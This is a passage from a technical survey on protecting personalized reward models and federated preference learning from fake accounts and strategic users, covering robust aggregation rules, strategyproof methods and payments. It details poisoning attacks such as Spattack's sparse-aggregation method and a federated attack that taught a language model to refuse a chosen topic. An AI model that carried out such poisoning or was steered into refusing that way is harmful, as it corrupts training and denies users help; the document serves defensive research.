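Removing flagged users protects the model best but also discards the most honest data. Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors tuned to catch nearly every fraudster also remove genuine users by mistake, which can defeat the purpose. If the 495 users flagged by mistake all belonged to one community of 500 people, removal would leave only five of its members in the training data.

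Down-weighting flagged users barely helps if the weights reflect each user's true probability of being honest. A flagged user still has an 85% chance of being honest, so the 90 flagged fakes keep most of their influence. A detector that gives graded scores would do better because it could further reduce the weight of the most suspicious users.

Human review gives the best balance in the table, but at ten minutes per case it would take almost 100 hours a month. The assumed accuracy may also be too high. A reviewer who reads only the labels has no more information than the detector and can't tell whether a user really prefers answers that recommend a certain product. Review is more useful when the reviewer can see account records or ask the user.

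### Honest minorities that look like attacks

If 100 fake users submit exactly the same labels as 100 honest users who share an unusual preference, a detector that uses only labels must give both groups the same result. It will either remove the honest users or accept the fake ones, even with a larger model or more training data.

In the position paper *Vision Paper*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue that no current method separates malicious feedback from honest disagreement. Their example is a community that truly distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation, both of whom could push a model in the same direction. The usual robust ways of combining updates, such as taking the median, assume that honest participants' updates are similar, which is false when their preferences conflict.

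The paper concerns federated training, where each client that sends updates may be a hospital or a single device. It suggests two partial remedies:

- **Trusted anchor clients.** The operator chooses a small set of clients it trusts and uses their updates to define a safe region. It then filters out updates that are too large or point in a very different direction.
- **Semantic invariance filtering.** The operator checks whether a client's preferences on safe prompts match known safe behavior.

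Jiang and colleagues say that both remedies would make attacks harder but that neither solves the underlying problem. They tested neither in their experiments. Anchors protect a minority only if some anchors share its views, so the choice of anchors partly determines whose disagreement is treated as honest. The second remedy should catch crude attacks, but a fake user who is truthful about everything except the target would pass. Members of an honest minority would also pass if their unusual views don't affect their answers to the safe prompts.

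One proposal for future research is to treat honest clients as variations on a shared set of preferences and exclude any client whose preferences are too far from that set. This would give operators a clear rule, but it would still classify a sincere group as malicious if its preferences differed too much.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Account and timing data can distinguish between groups of users who give identical labels. GSD, a detector in the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, divides each item's rating history into fixed time intervals to find candidate groups, then ranks them by how suspicious they are. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) examines whether the same accounts recur.

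Such evidence is weaker the more often honest groups produce it too. Suppose an operator finds 100 users with matching unusual labels and thinks there is a 20% chance that they are fake, so the odds are 1 to 4. The operator then learns that all the accounts joined within one day. If half of fake groups do this but only 1% of honest communities do, the odds become 50 to 4, or a 93% chance that the group is fake. But honest communities often arrive together after someone posts a link in a forum. If 10% of honest communities join within one day, the chance that the group is fake is only 56%.

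Attackers can also spread out their registrations, so timing evidence works best against attackers in a hurry. Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they don't stop coordinated real people, and they deter some honest users. The community in Jiang's example distrusts institutions, so its members may be especially reluctant to hand over identity documents. If the operator treated their refusal as evidence of fraud, it would exclude the honest minority it was trying to distinguish from attackers.

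## Combining signals so that a minority cannot control the result

A detector cannot distinguish fake users from an honest minority when both give the same labels. Robust aggregation combines everyone's signals with a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme inputs cannot control, so it doesn't need to identify the fake users. Most of these rules come from federated learning, where each user's device sends the server an update (a list of proposed changes to the shared parameters) instead of labels. An operator who stores all the labels centrally can apply the same rules by computing one update per user.

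### Four rules applied to seven updates

Suppose seven users each propose a change to one parameter. Five honest users propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, which average 3.4, and two malicious users both propose 50. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, describe four common ways to combine such updates. (Researchers call a client "Byzantine" if it may send the server anything at all.)

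- The **mean** adds the updates and divides by their number, which gives 16.7.
- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which here is 5.
- The **trimmed mean** also treats each parameter separately. It drops the c largest and c smallest values and averages the rest. With c = 2, it averages 3, 5 and 6 to get 4.7.
- **Krum** picks one user's whole update. If the operator expects f attackers among n users, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and keeps the update with the smallest total. Here it uses three neighbors and picks 3.

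The table adds a subtler attack in which the malicious users both propose 6, as one honest user did.

| Rule | Result with false updates of 50 | Result with false updates of 6 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.7 | 4.1 | A single user, however large the group |
| Median | 5 | 5 | Half of all users |
| Trimmed mean | 4.7 | 4.7 | The share trimmed from each end (here, a third attacker breaks it) |
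| Krum | 3 | 6 | Just under half in a large group |

Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 users when f of them are attackers (*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, 2026), so seven users are just enough for two attackers. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no rule can guarantee a result near the honest participants' average once half the participants are malicious.

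A rule that attackers can't control may still give them some influence. The median of the five honest updates is 3, and two high values raise it to 5 whether they are 6 or 50. Against the subtler attack, the mean comes closest to the honest average, and Krum picks the attackers' value because three updates are identical. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) addresses this weakness by reducing trust in clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. Its tests used image classification. With preference labels, the same penalty could fall on honest people who agree with each other.

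### Why each response has its own breakdown point

Even when only 1% of users are fake, they may be able to control the median for some parameters. The median's breakdown point of one half applies to the users who send an update for a given parameter, and in a recommender that may be very few. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this sparse aggregation in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* and use it to design a family of attacks named Spattack.

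In the systems they attack, each item has an embedding, and only people who interacted with the item can compute a meaningful update for it. If the server took the median over all users, most of the values would be zero and the item's embedding would hardly change. The server therefore has to aggregate each item separately:

$$v_j^{t+1} = v_j^t - \eta \cdot \text{AGR}\left(\{\nabla v_j^{i,t} : i \in U_j\}\right)$$

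Here $v_j^t$ is item j's embedding in round t, $U_j$ is the set of users who interacted with item j, $\nabla v_j^{i,t}$ is user i's update, $\eta$ is the step size, and AGR is the aggregation rule.

Zhang and colleagues' first proposition is that a single malicious client can stop a model that uses the mean from learning. For each item, the client sends the negative of the sum of all honest updates,

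$$\nabla \tilde v_j = -\sum_{i \in U_j} \nabla v_j^{i}$$

so that the total is zero and the embedding stays where it is. The client has to know the honest updates to do this.

The second proposition concerns robust rules. If an item has d honest updates and $\tilde n$ malicious clients all send it false ones, the false share is $\tilde n/(d+\tilde n)$. This exceeds the rule's breakdown point $\alpha$ whenever

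$$d < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n$$

For the median, $\alpha$ is one half, so attackers control any item on which they outnumber honest users. Zhang and colleagues then assume that popularity follows a power law, in which the share of items with x interactions is $Cx^{-\beta}$. If $d_0$ is the threshold on the right-hand side above, adding up the shares of all items below it shows that attackers can control at least

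$$1 - \frac{C\,d_0^{\,1-\beta}}{\beta-1}$$

of the items.

One example is a dataset from Steam, an online game store, with 3,753 users and 5,134 games. If 5% of clients are malicious, each game can receive up to 197 false updates, one from each attacker. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, so the attackers can match or outnumber honest users on nearly every game. The average game has only 22 interactions, so 23 malicious clients, or 0.6% of the total, could control the median of its updates.

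In a personalized reward model such as CoPL, all users' labels train the shared adapter and the message-passing matrices, so a robust rule would have thousands of honest updates to combine for those parameters. A response's embedding depends much more on the few people who judged it. An expert adapter falls in between, since it learns from the users whom the gate assigns to it. If an expert served 100 people with a rare taste, 101 fake users who reached it could control the median of its updates, even if they made up 1% of all users.

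### Attack results with and without defenses

For each honest user, Zhang and colleagues hid one item the user had chosen, mixed it with 100 random items, and checked whether the model ranked it in the top ten. Random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The table shows how often the model succeeded on Steam under the strongest version of Spattack, in which the attackers know all honest updates and can send false ones for every item. Norm clipping, the last defense, shrinks any update that exceeds a set length. For the four defenses, the figures without an attack are approximate because they come from published percentage drops.

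| Rule | No attack | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Median | 51% | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| Trimmed mean | 69% | 25% | 7% | 6% |
| Krum | 47% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| Norm clipping | 69% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

When at least 3% of clients were malicious, three robust rules (the median, trimmed mean and Krum) did worse than the plain mean and worse than guessing. Under the mean, the false updates cancel the honest ones and the model stays untrained. But a robust rule selects the false updates on most items, so the model trains in the wrong direction. The median and Krum also lowered performance by about 20 percentage points when nobody was attacking.

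Norm clipping did much better when data were plentiful. On a MovieLens dataset with about 270 interactions per film, 3% malicious clients lowered norm clipping's success rate by 5%, to 43%, while the median's rate fell to 8%. With 5% malicious clients, norm clipping's rate fell to 21%.

Attackers who knew nothing about honest updates could send random noise instead. In one version, each attacker also targeted no more items than the most active honest user had rated. On Steam, the median's success rate fell to 8% when 5% of clients were attackers of this kind. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, which has more interactions per item than Steam, 5% barely affected the median, but 10% reduced its success rate by four-fifths. Spattack also worked against a federated graph network, although the attackers sent false updates only for the item embeddings, not for the network's shared weights.

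### False labels and false updates

Fake users of a centrally trained reward model can't send arbitrary updates, because the operator computes the updates from their labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a comparable attack, in which malicious clients reversed their labels but otherwise followed the training procedure. With 3% malicious clients and no defense, this attack lowered the success rate on Steam from 69% to 64%, while the most effective version of Spattack lowered it to 3%. However, the label-reversal attack did not target any particular item, and overall accuracy may not reveal a targeted attack.

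*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that poisoned data harm a model's performance on new examples less than arbitrary updates do, because the loss function constrains the updates that poisoned data produce. In a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, for example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between two scores is at most 1 in magnitude, even for a false label.

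This limit is less reassuring if one account can submit unlimited data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalized learning, in which each user's local model is tied to a common global one. It proves that if the losses are convex and users with enough data can recover their own preferences, a fabricated dataset can move the global model as far as a steady stream of false updates could. The theorem doesn't limit how much data the attacker can fabricate, so capping labels per account would probably weaken the attack.

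Robust rules can even be worse than the mean when attackers can only change labels. Peng and colleagues show that this happens when honest participants differ greatly from one another. If $\delta$ is the malicious share and $\xi$ measures how much honest participants differ, their error bound for the mean is proportional to $\delta^2\xi^2$. The bound for the trimmed mean is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta^2\xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2}$$

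The extra factor is only 1.04 when 1% of participants are malicious, but it reaches 25 at 40%.

The experiments compared robust rules with the mean on two image datasets, using ten participants, one of whom had false labels. When every participant had similar data, robust rules usually matched or beat the mean. When each participant had images of only one class, the mean was the most accurate, and the trimmed mean failed on neural networks. Users of a personalized reward model also differ from one another, so an operator shouldn't assume that replacing the mean with a median will help. The experiments measured general accuracy and don't show which rule best protects a single target response.

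### Pairs that attackers choose and pairs they receive at random

The median of the labels on a single pair is the majority vote. If three honest users prefer a to b, four fake users who prefer b control the result. If the honest users split two to one in favor of a, two fake users are enough. These examples only illustrate how weak the protection would be, since CoPL sums the loss over all labels and does not take a median for each pair.

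Suppose 100 fake users give 8 labels each and can choose their pairs. At four per pair, their 800 labels could overturn 200 pairs that have three honest labels each. If the platform assigns them random pairs from CoPL's 25,993, they supply an average of 0.03 labels per pair, and the chance that a given pair receives four or more fake labels is less than one in 25 million. Random assignment therefore protects pairs with few labels in a way that no aggregation rule can.

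Some pairs would still be exposed. At CoPL's lower label density, about 1,200 pairs should have no honest label, and about 36 of those would have a single fake label. Another 3,700 or so would have one honest label, and a fake label could produce a tie on about 110 of them. But the attacker can't choose which pairs these are. If 2% of all pairs involve the kind of response the attacker wants to promote, fewer than one of the 36 would be useful.

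### Remedies and what they cost people with rare tastes

An operator could ignore a pair of responses until enough people have labeled it. In CoPL's sparser setting, a minimum of five labels would keep only about 20% of pairs and 37% of labels. Fake labels would count toward the minimum unless the operator counted only labels from accounts it had reason to trust. A service that assigns comparisons could instead use fewer pairs, since 80,000 labels on 2,600 pairs would average about 31 per pair. Both approaches are most likely to drop responses that interest few people, so users with rare tastes would lose the most training data.

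Another option is to borrow evidence from similar responses. Suppose support for a response is

$$\frac{\text{labels in favor} + k s}{\text{all labels} + k}$$

where s is the support for similar responses and k is the number of labels that the borrowed evidence counts for. With three honest labels in favor and four fake ones against, support is 43% without borrowing. If similar responses have 90% support and k is 10, it rises to 71%. But the same formula would override three honest people who all like a response in an unpopular style. If similar responses have 10% support, theirs falls from 100% to 31%. Borrowing only from users with similar tastes would reduce this cost, but fake users could imitate them.

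Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues propose FoundationFL, which strengthens the median in a related way. The server finds the update farthest from the most extreme values, adds several copies of it and takes the median of the enlarged set. In the seven-update example with false updates of 50, the server would copy the 6, and two copies would raise the median from 5 to 6. The method assumes that most clients are honest, which may not be true of the few users who judged a particular response. The copies also pull the result toward one chosen update, so unusual honest updates have less influence.

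Caps on each user's influence do not require an honest majority. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out that with a huge number of items, some will have no honest ratings at all, so one malicious voter controls their median. They propose a regularized median, which chooses the score z that minimizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter n's score. The first term pulls the result toward zero, the default score. No voter can move the result by more than L, so F malicious voters can move it by at most F × L.

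Suppose L is 0.1 and three honest users give a response a score of 1. The regularized median is 0.3. If four fake users then give it −1, the regularized median falls to −0.1, whereas the ordinary median falls from 1 to −1. The cap limits the damage, but the sign still changes. The cap also holds down the scores of responses that few people rate, because the result can reach 1 only if at least ten users give a score of 1.

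Allouah and colleagues build a full voting system from this rule and a similar one for the mean. To guarantee that it recovers preferences everyone shares, the system needs more raters as L shrinks. When L = 0.1 and the largest gap between scores is four times the smallest, the guarantee requires 1,280 raters per item. In simulations with 150 voters, setting L to 0.1 slightly lowered accuracy when nobody was malicious but improved it during an attack.

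In personalized models like those that Farhadkhani and colleagues study, an operator can cap each user's influence by changing the penalty that ties their model to the global one. With a squared penalty, a user pulls harder on the global model the farther their own model is from it. Without the square, the pull has a fixed maximum. In the researchers' experiments, this change kept attackers from steering the model wherever they wanted. The cap also limits sincere people with extreme views, but it doesn't remove their data. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that discarding outliers can amount to ignoring minorities' views.

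Checking updates against trusted reference data can work even when most clients are malicious. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, 2025) proposes that the server test each client's update on a dataset it trusts and keep the updates with the lowest error. A related method, from *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), needs only an honest server and one honest client. Each method beat the median, trimmed mean and Krum in most of its tests, which used image data.

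Unlike images, tastes have no correct labels. As with trusted anchor clients, reference data protect people with rare tastes only if the data include those tastes. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues also object that a server rarely knows how its clients' data are distributed, and that collecting reference data from clients may violate the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

Operators can also split users into groups, train a separate model on each and take a majority vote among the models. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. They prove that the chosen action stays the same if the number of malicious agents is below a threshold. In the worst case, each fake user corrupts a different group, so withstanding 100 of them would require at least 201 groups. With 10,000 users,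 each group would have about 50 people and 400 labels, which is very little to train on. A majority vote would also erase minority preferences unless each model was personalized.

### Federated preference learning remains untested

Nobody appears to have published a test of robust aggregation in federated preference learning in 2025 or 2026. *FIRM* (2025), a federated method for aligning language models, combines its clients' adapters by plain averaging. The closest attack result is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), on federated instruction tuning, where clients train a language model on example answers instead of preferences. Malicious clients taught the shared model to refuse requests about a chosen topic. When malicious clients made up 10% of all clients, the model refused fewer than 10% of these requests, and it refused more as their share grew.

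Jiang and colleagues argue that federated training should be safer than central training, because each attacker influences only a local contribution and robust aggregation rules can limit the effect. Spattack is evidence that this may not hold for parameters that few users update. Jiang and colleagues' experiments had no attackers and used only five clients and a total of 120 preference pairs for training and testing. With five clients, Krum's guarantee would cover only one attacker.

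They propose a benchmark in which, for example, 10% of clients are malicious and researchers report results only for honest clients, including the one the model serves worst. To detect the weakness that Spattack exploits, it would also need to report results for responses with few honest labels separately from those with many.

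## Reducing the gain from strategic misreporting

Many users who distort their feedback are exaggerating to pull a shared model toward their own taste. They have no reason to do so if honest labels work just as well, whereas a saboteur will look for a way around whatever rule the operator chooses. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, point out that defenses against saboteurs usually assume an honest majority, which may not exist if users gain by exaggerating. A method is strategyproof if no user can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the other users report.

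Suppose three users share a chatbot and want answers of 100, 150 and 350 words. If the operator sets the length to the mean of their reports, honest reports give 200 words, but the third user can get 350 by reporting 800. If the operator uses the median, honest reports give 150 words. The third user can't raise this by reporting a higher number, and reporting one below 150 would only make the answers shorter. The other two can't gain by lying either, so the median is strategyproof here.

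Users can exaggerate their preferences by always picking the response they like more, even though preference labels contain no number to inflate. If a user would honestly pick the more concise answer 73% of the time, always picking it changes about two labels in eight.

### How one user can mislead a shared model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k users who each label n fixed pairs. The system uses the labels to choose one policy (a rule for answering prompts) for everyone, aiming to maximize the users' average reward, or social welfare. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and a user misreports by labeling as if they had different weights.

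In one example, the first user cares only about the first feature and the second user only about the second. The first user then pretends to dislike the second feature.

| Response | Features | First user's true reward | Second user's reward | Honest total | First user's claimed reward | Total with the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

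When one user lies, a method that maximizes the total reported reward switches from a to b. The liar's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off user.

Misreporting can do almost unlimited damage. In a simplified version of another of their examples, ten users each get a reward of 1 from response a and nothing from b, and an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Response b also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh user claims to value that feature at 11, b wins by 11 to 10, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. This works only if the system accepts a claim eleven times as strong as anyone else's, so limiting the strength of each user's estimated preferences would help.

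### Why every strategyproof method has a bad worst case

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method can lose at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the achievable welfare in the worst case. With ten users, that is 90%, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections. If no voter can gain by lying, a deterministic voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or never elect more than two of the candidates. The argument has four steps:

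1. Turn an election into a preference-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a user who gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost nothing from the rest.
2. A strategyproof learning method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must have a dictator or only two possible outcomes.
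3. If it has a dictator, suppose that the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice, and that everyone else's favorite is the dictator's second choice. The dictator's favorite gives a total reward of about 1, while the other response would give nearly k.
4. If it has only two possible outcomes, suppose that nobody likes either of them. The total reward is then close to zero.

Choosing a random user's favorite doesn't avoid the problem. If every user has a different favorite but all share a second choice, the random choice gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly k.

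The theorem applies only when there are at least three options. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that only chooses between two responses, and prove that holding a separate vote on each pair is strategyproof. Ordinary RLHF approaches such a vote if users always pick the response they prefer and the training pairs match those the model will face. Users then have no room to exaggerate, because their honest labels are completely consistent. A system that picks the best of several candidates has at least three options, so it meets the theorem's condition.

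They also study random dictatorship, which answers each prompt as a randomly chosen user would want. It is strategyproof, but its worst-case welfare loss is unlimited because it can follow the weak preferences of a large majority over the strong preferences of a few. On four real datasets, including one with 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, it lost a limited share of the achievable welfare, so the worst case may not reflect typical losses.

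### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a user's labels most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each user's labels.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that are still plausible given that user's labels. More labels make the set smaller.
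3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each user and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favorable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three users have true weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 for conciseness, and the system estimates each to within 0.3. The plausible ranges are 0.2 to 0.8, −0.1 to 0.5, and −0.6 to 0. The median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, so the cautious choice is to favor neither concise nor wordy answers. If the second user exaggerates enough to look like the first, the median is at least 0.2, and the second user gains because the system now favors concise answers.

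With enough labels to know each weight to within 0.1, honest reports put the median between 0.1 and 0.3. The system then favors concise answers anyway, so users gain nothing by exaggerating. The method is only approximately strategyproof because users' weights are uncertain.

The guarantee requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that a policy can adjust each feature independently. The second condition fails if, for example, concise answers are necessarily less detailed. When the second condition holds, the best policy depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, and users can't gain by reversing the sign of their own weight.

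With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that user i can gain by misreporting is

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the user's pairs provide evidence about every policy the system might choose. C is a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Quadrupling the number of labels per user halves the bound. With eight features, and leaving out the logarithm, the square root is 1 for a user with 8 labels and 0.1 for a user with 800. The bound therefore promises little to someone with the 5 to 15 labels that are typical for personalized reward models.

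The bound on lost welfare is even less suited to such services. Apart from logarithms and a coverage factor, it is the sum of a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and one proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Going from 10 users to 10,000 shrinks the first term but multiplies the second by 1,000. To offset that increase, each user would have to give a million times as many labels. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

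The first term also relies on the median being close to the average in a large group, which is not true of every population. If 60% of users have a weight of 0.1 and 40% have a weight of −1, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.34, however many users join. The method would then favor the majority's weak preference over the minority's strong one.

### Charging users for the harm they cause

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the harm their report does to everyone else. In the two-response example above, the first user's honest report doesn't harm the second user, because response a would have won anyway. The first user therefore pays nothing and keeps a reward of 0.5. Lying lowers the second user's reward by 0.5, so the first user has to pay 0.5 and is left with only 0.25.

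*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to groups, such as hospitals, that jointly pay for one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values the responses it likes least. With VCG-style payments, honest reporting is always a group's best strategy, and honest groups never lose by taking part.

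They tested the payments with Llama 2 7B, using one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other group, but the higher payment outweighed the gain.

Park and colleagues design payments for individual users, who report how likely they are to prefer each answer instead of picking one. In their example, the system takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. One user honestly gives the first answer 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The combined result is 33%. If that user claims 87% instead, the result becomes 60%, which is what they wanted, no matter how many other users there are. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the system charges users according to how much further their report moves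 the result from everyone else's opinions.

| Approach | What users provide | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Many labels each, on pairs that cover all the features | Estimate each user's weights separately and avoid heavy pooling |
| Sun and colleagues | A reward model and a group size | Charge each group, and either run an extra training for each one or approximate the result |
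| Park and colleagues | A probability for each answer | Charge individuals for their feedback |

Sun and colleagues' method would suit a few business customers better than thousands of individuals. Its approximations use either saved versions of the model, which weaken the guarantee, or shorter training runs, which can produce negative payments. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as taxes, or that AI companies could build them into what they pay their labelers. But a chat service seems unlikely to charge people for clicking a thumbs-up button.

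*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also mentions peer prediction, which pays people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers. One version rewards agreement with others, which would discourage people from reporting the unusual preferences that a personalized model needs to learn.

### What changes when everyone gets their own score

These results apply to a single policy shared by all users. A personalized reward model scores answers separately for each user, so users who lie about their tastes risk getting worse answers themselves. If the model had enough honest data and did not pool data across users, nobody would have a reason to misreport. Because it does pool data, three incentives to misreport remain.

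Pooling gives users one reason to misreport. Suppose a user wants 350-word answers, the pooled estimate is 200 words, and the system puts 75% of the weight on the pool, as Allouah and colleagues recommend in their simplest example for someone with 8 data points. An honest report gives $0.25 \times 350 + 0.75 \times 200$, or about 238 words. If the user could report a number directly, reporting 800 would give exactly 350. With 200 data points, their formula, which also allows for adversarial participants, puts only 19% of the weight on the pool, so the user would only have to report about 385 to get 350. Users with unusual preferences and short histories therefore have the most to gain from exaggerating.

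Replacing a pooled mean with a median would protect other users, though it would not remove this incentive. If thousands of people who already want long answers exaggerate that preference, the mean rises but the median stays the same.

Users also care which features the model learns. Someone who cares about a rarely used feature benefits if the shared representation includes it, and may exaggerate to make that more likely. Nobody appears to have proved a strategyproofness result for learned features.

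The third incentive is to change other people's answers, as a seller or activist might want to. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) address this case, calling a method user-targeted strategyproof if lying can't bring another person's model closer to what the liar wants. Their system, Licchavi, ties each personal model to a common one and limits each user's pull on each parameter of the common model. They prove that a user who gives enough honest data will get an accurate personal model, whatever other users do.

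Licchavi is guaranteed to be strategyproof only if users have enough data and the training loss splits into a separate part for each parameter. Preference labels usually violate the second condition, because two responses tend to differ in several ways. In a test on tweets from 100 people, Licchavi predicted words about as well as a standard method, but the test included no strategic users.

An operator could check for remaining incentives to misreport by searching for the false labels that most improve a simulated user's own results. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such searches can miss the most effective false labels and make a system look safer than it is.

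### Why honest incentives do not stop fake accounts

Strategyproofness assumes that each person has one account. In the answer-length example, the user who wants 350 words could open two more accounts and truthfully report 350 from each. The five reports would be 100, 150, 350, 350 and 350, and the median would rise from 150 to 350.

Extra accounts move the median less in a large group. If 100 fake users join 10,000 honest ones and all ask for very long answers, the median moves only to the honest users' 50.5th percentile. But on responses that few people have judged, fake users can still outnumber honest ones and set the median wherever they like. The attacker also doesn't need good answers on the fake accounts, so the risk of spoiling their personalization isn't a deterrent.

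Payments can fail as well. In the VCG example, suppose the first user tells the same lie from two accounts. Response b would still win if either account were removed, so neither account changes the outcome on its own and the user pays nothing. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) lists VCG among the mechanisms that are vulnerable when new identities cost nothing.

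A rule is false-name-proof if users can't gain by lying or by opening extra accounts. According to *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), the best such rule for choosing a point on a line always picks the leftmost report. In the example, everyone would get 100-word answers. The user who wants 350 words could not lengthen the answers with any number of accounts, but a saboteur with one account could make everyone's answers as short as they liked.

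*Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) proves a more restrictive result for cases where each person controls several reports. If the system can't tell which reports come from the same person, the only strategyproof rules ignore the reports and always give the same outcome. An operator should therefore record which account gave each label, though this does not help if one person controls many accounts.

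The remaining option is to make extra accounts unprofitable. If a seller would gain $1,000 from an attack that needs 100 accounts, each account would have to cost more than $10. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that an operator may not have to verify everyone. The system checks whether certain groups of reports came from different people and discards some of the reports if they did not. A service could likewise check identities only when a small group of accounts could change a result.

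## Limiting what passes between users and testing the result

An operator who can't reliably identify fake users can still limit how much each honest user's rewards depend on other people's labels. Such limits usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so the operator needs to know how much pooling users' labels improves it.

### How much to pool

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. One contained summaries labeled by five people, and the other two used six and eight simulated users. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method, which trains one model on everyone's labels and gives each user an embedding, improved on it by up to 6%. On the summaries, where users mostly agreed, nearly all the methods did about equally well.

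Pooling added 6% for these users, who each had thousands of labels and hardly needed it. It should add far more for someone with seven labels. The researchers also tested new users with 30 to 300 labels. Giving a newcomer the model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using one model for everyone. CoPL's average for new users nearly copies the single best match, so a newcomer may gain little from it and still be exposed to a fake user who closely matches them.

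Pooling can also serve users with minority preferences poorly. A separate model learned the preferences of one simulated user who agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs, but the best pooled method learned them only partly. However, when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model separately on each user's preferences, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%.

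Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much exposure to accept. In CoPL, averaging over similar users raised accuracy for new users by 2.4 percentage points over using only their own labels. A targeted attack may lower average accuracy by only about half a point, so pooling would still give higher average accuracy during the attack, even though users got much worse answers on the subject the attacker chose. It makes more sense to decide how large a loss is acceptable on any one kind of response, and to pool less where bad answers do the most harm, such as in medical or financial advice.

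A simple way to reduce pooling as a user's history grows is to compute two scores for each response, one from the user's own labels and one from the pooled model. The pooled score gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{c}{c+m}$$

where m is the number of labels the user has given and c is the number at which both scores count equally. If c is 24, the pooled score has 75% of the weight for a user with 8 labels, 50% with 24 and 10% with 216. An attack that raises the pooled score of a target response by 0.4 would then raise these users' combined scores by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.04.

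The operator can choose c by experiment. It takes users with long histories, hides all but 8 or 24 of each user's labels, and checks which value of c best predicts the hidden labels, with and without simulated fake users in the pool. The rule works only if other people's labels do not affect the personal score. In CoPL they affect every embedding, so the operator would have to fit the personal score separately, on frozen features learned from vetted data.

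Besides limiting what a user receives from the pool, as this rule does, the operator can limit what an account contributes. For example, the operator could give a new account pooled scores from the first day but keep its labels out of training for a few weeks. Newcomers would lose little, and the operator would have time to check the account.

### Defenses inside the graph

Most research on defending message passing uses graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a standard type of graph neural network, to classify papers in citation networks. Four kinds of defense could also work on a preference graph, though none of the tests below used such a graph.

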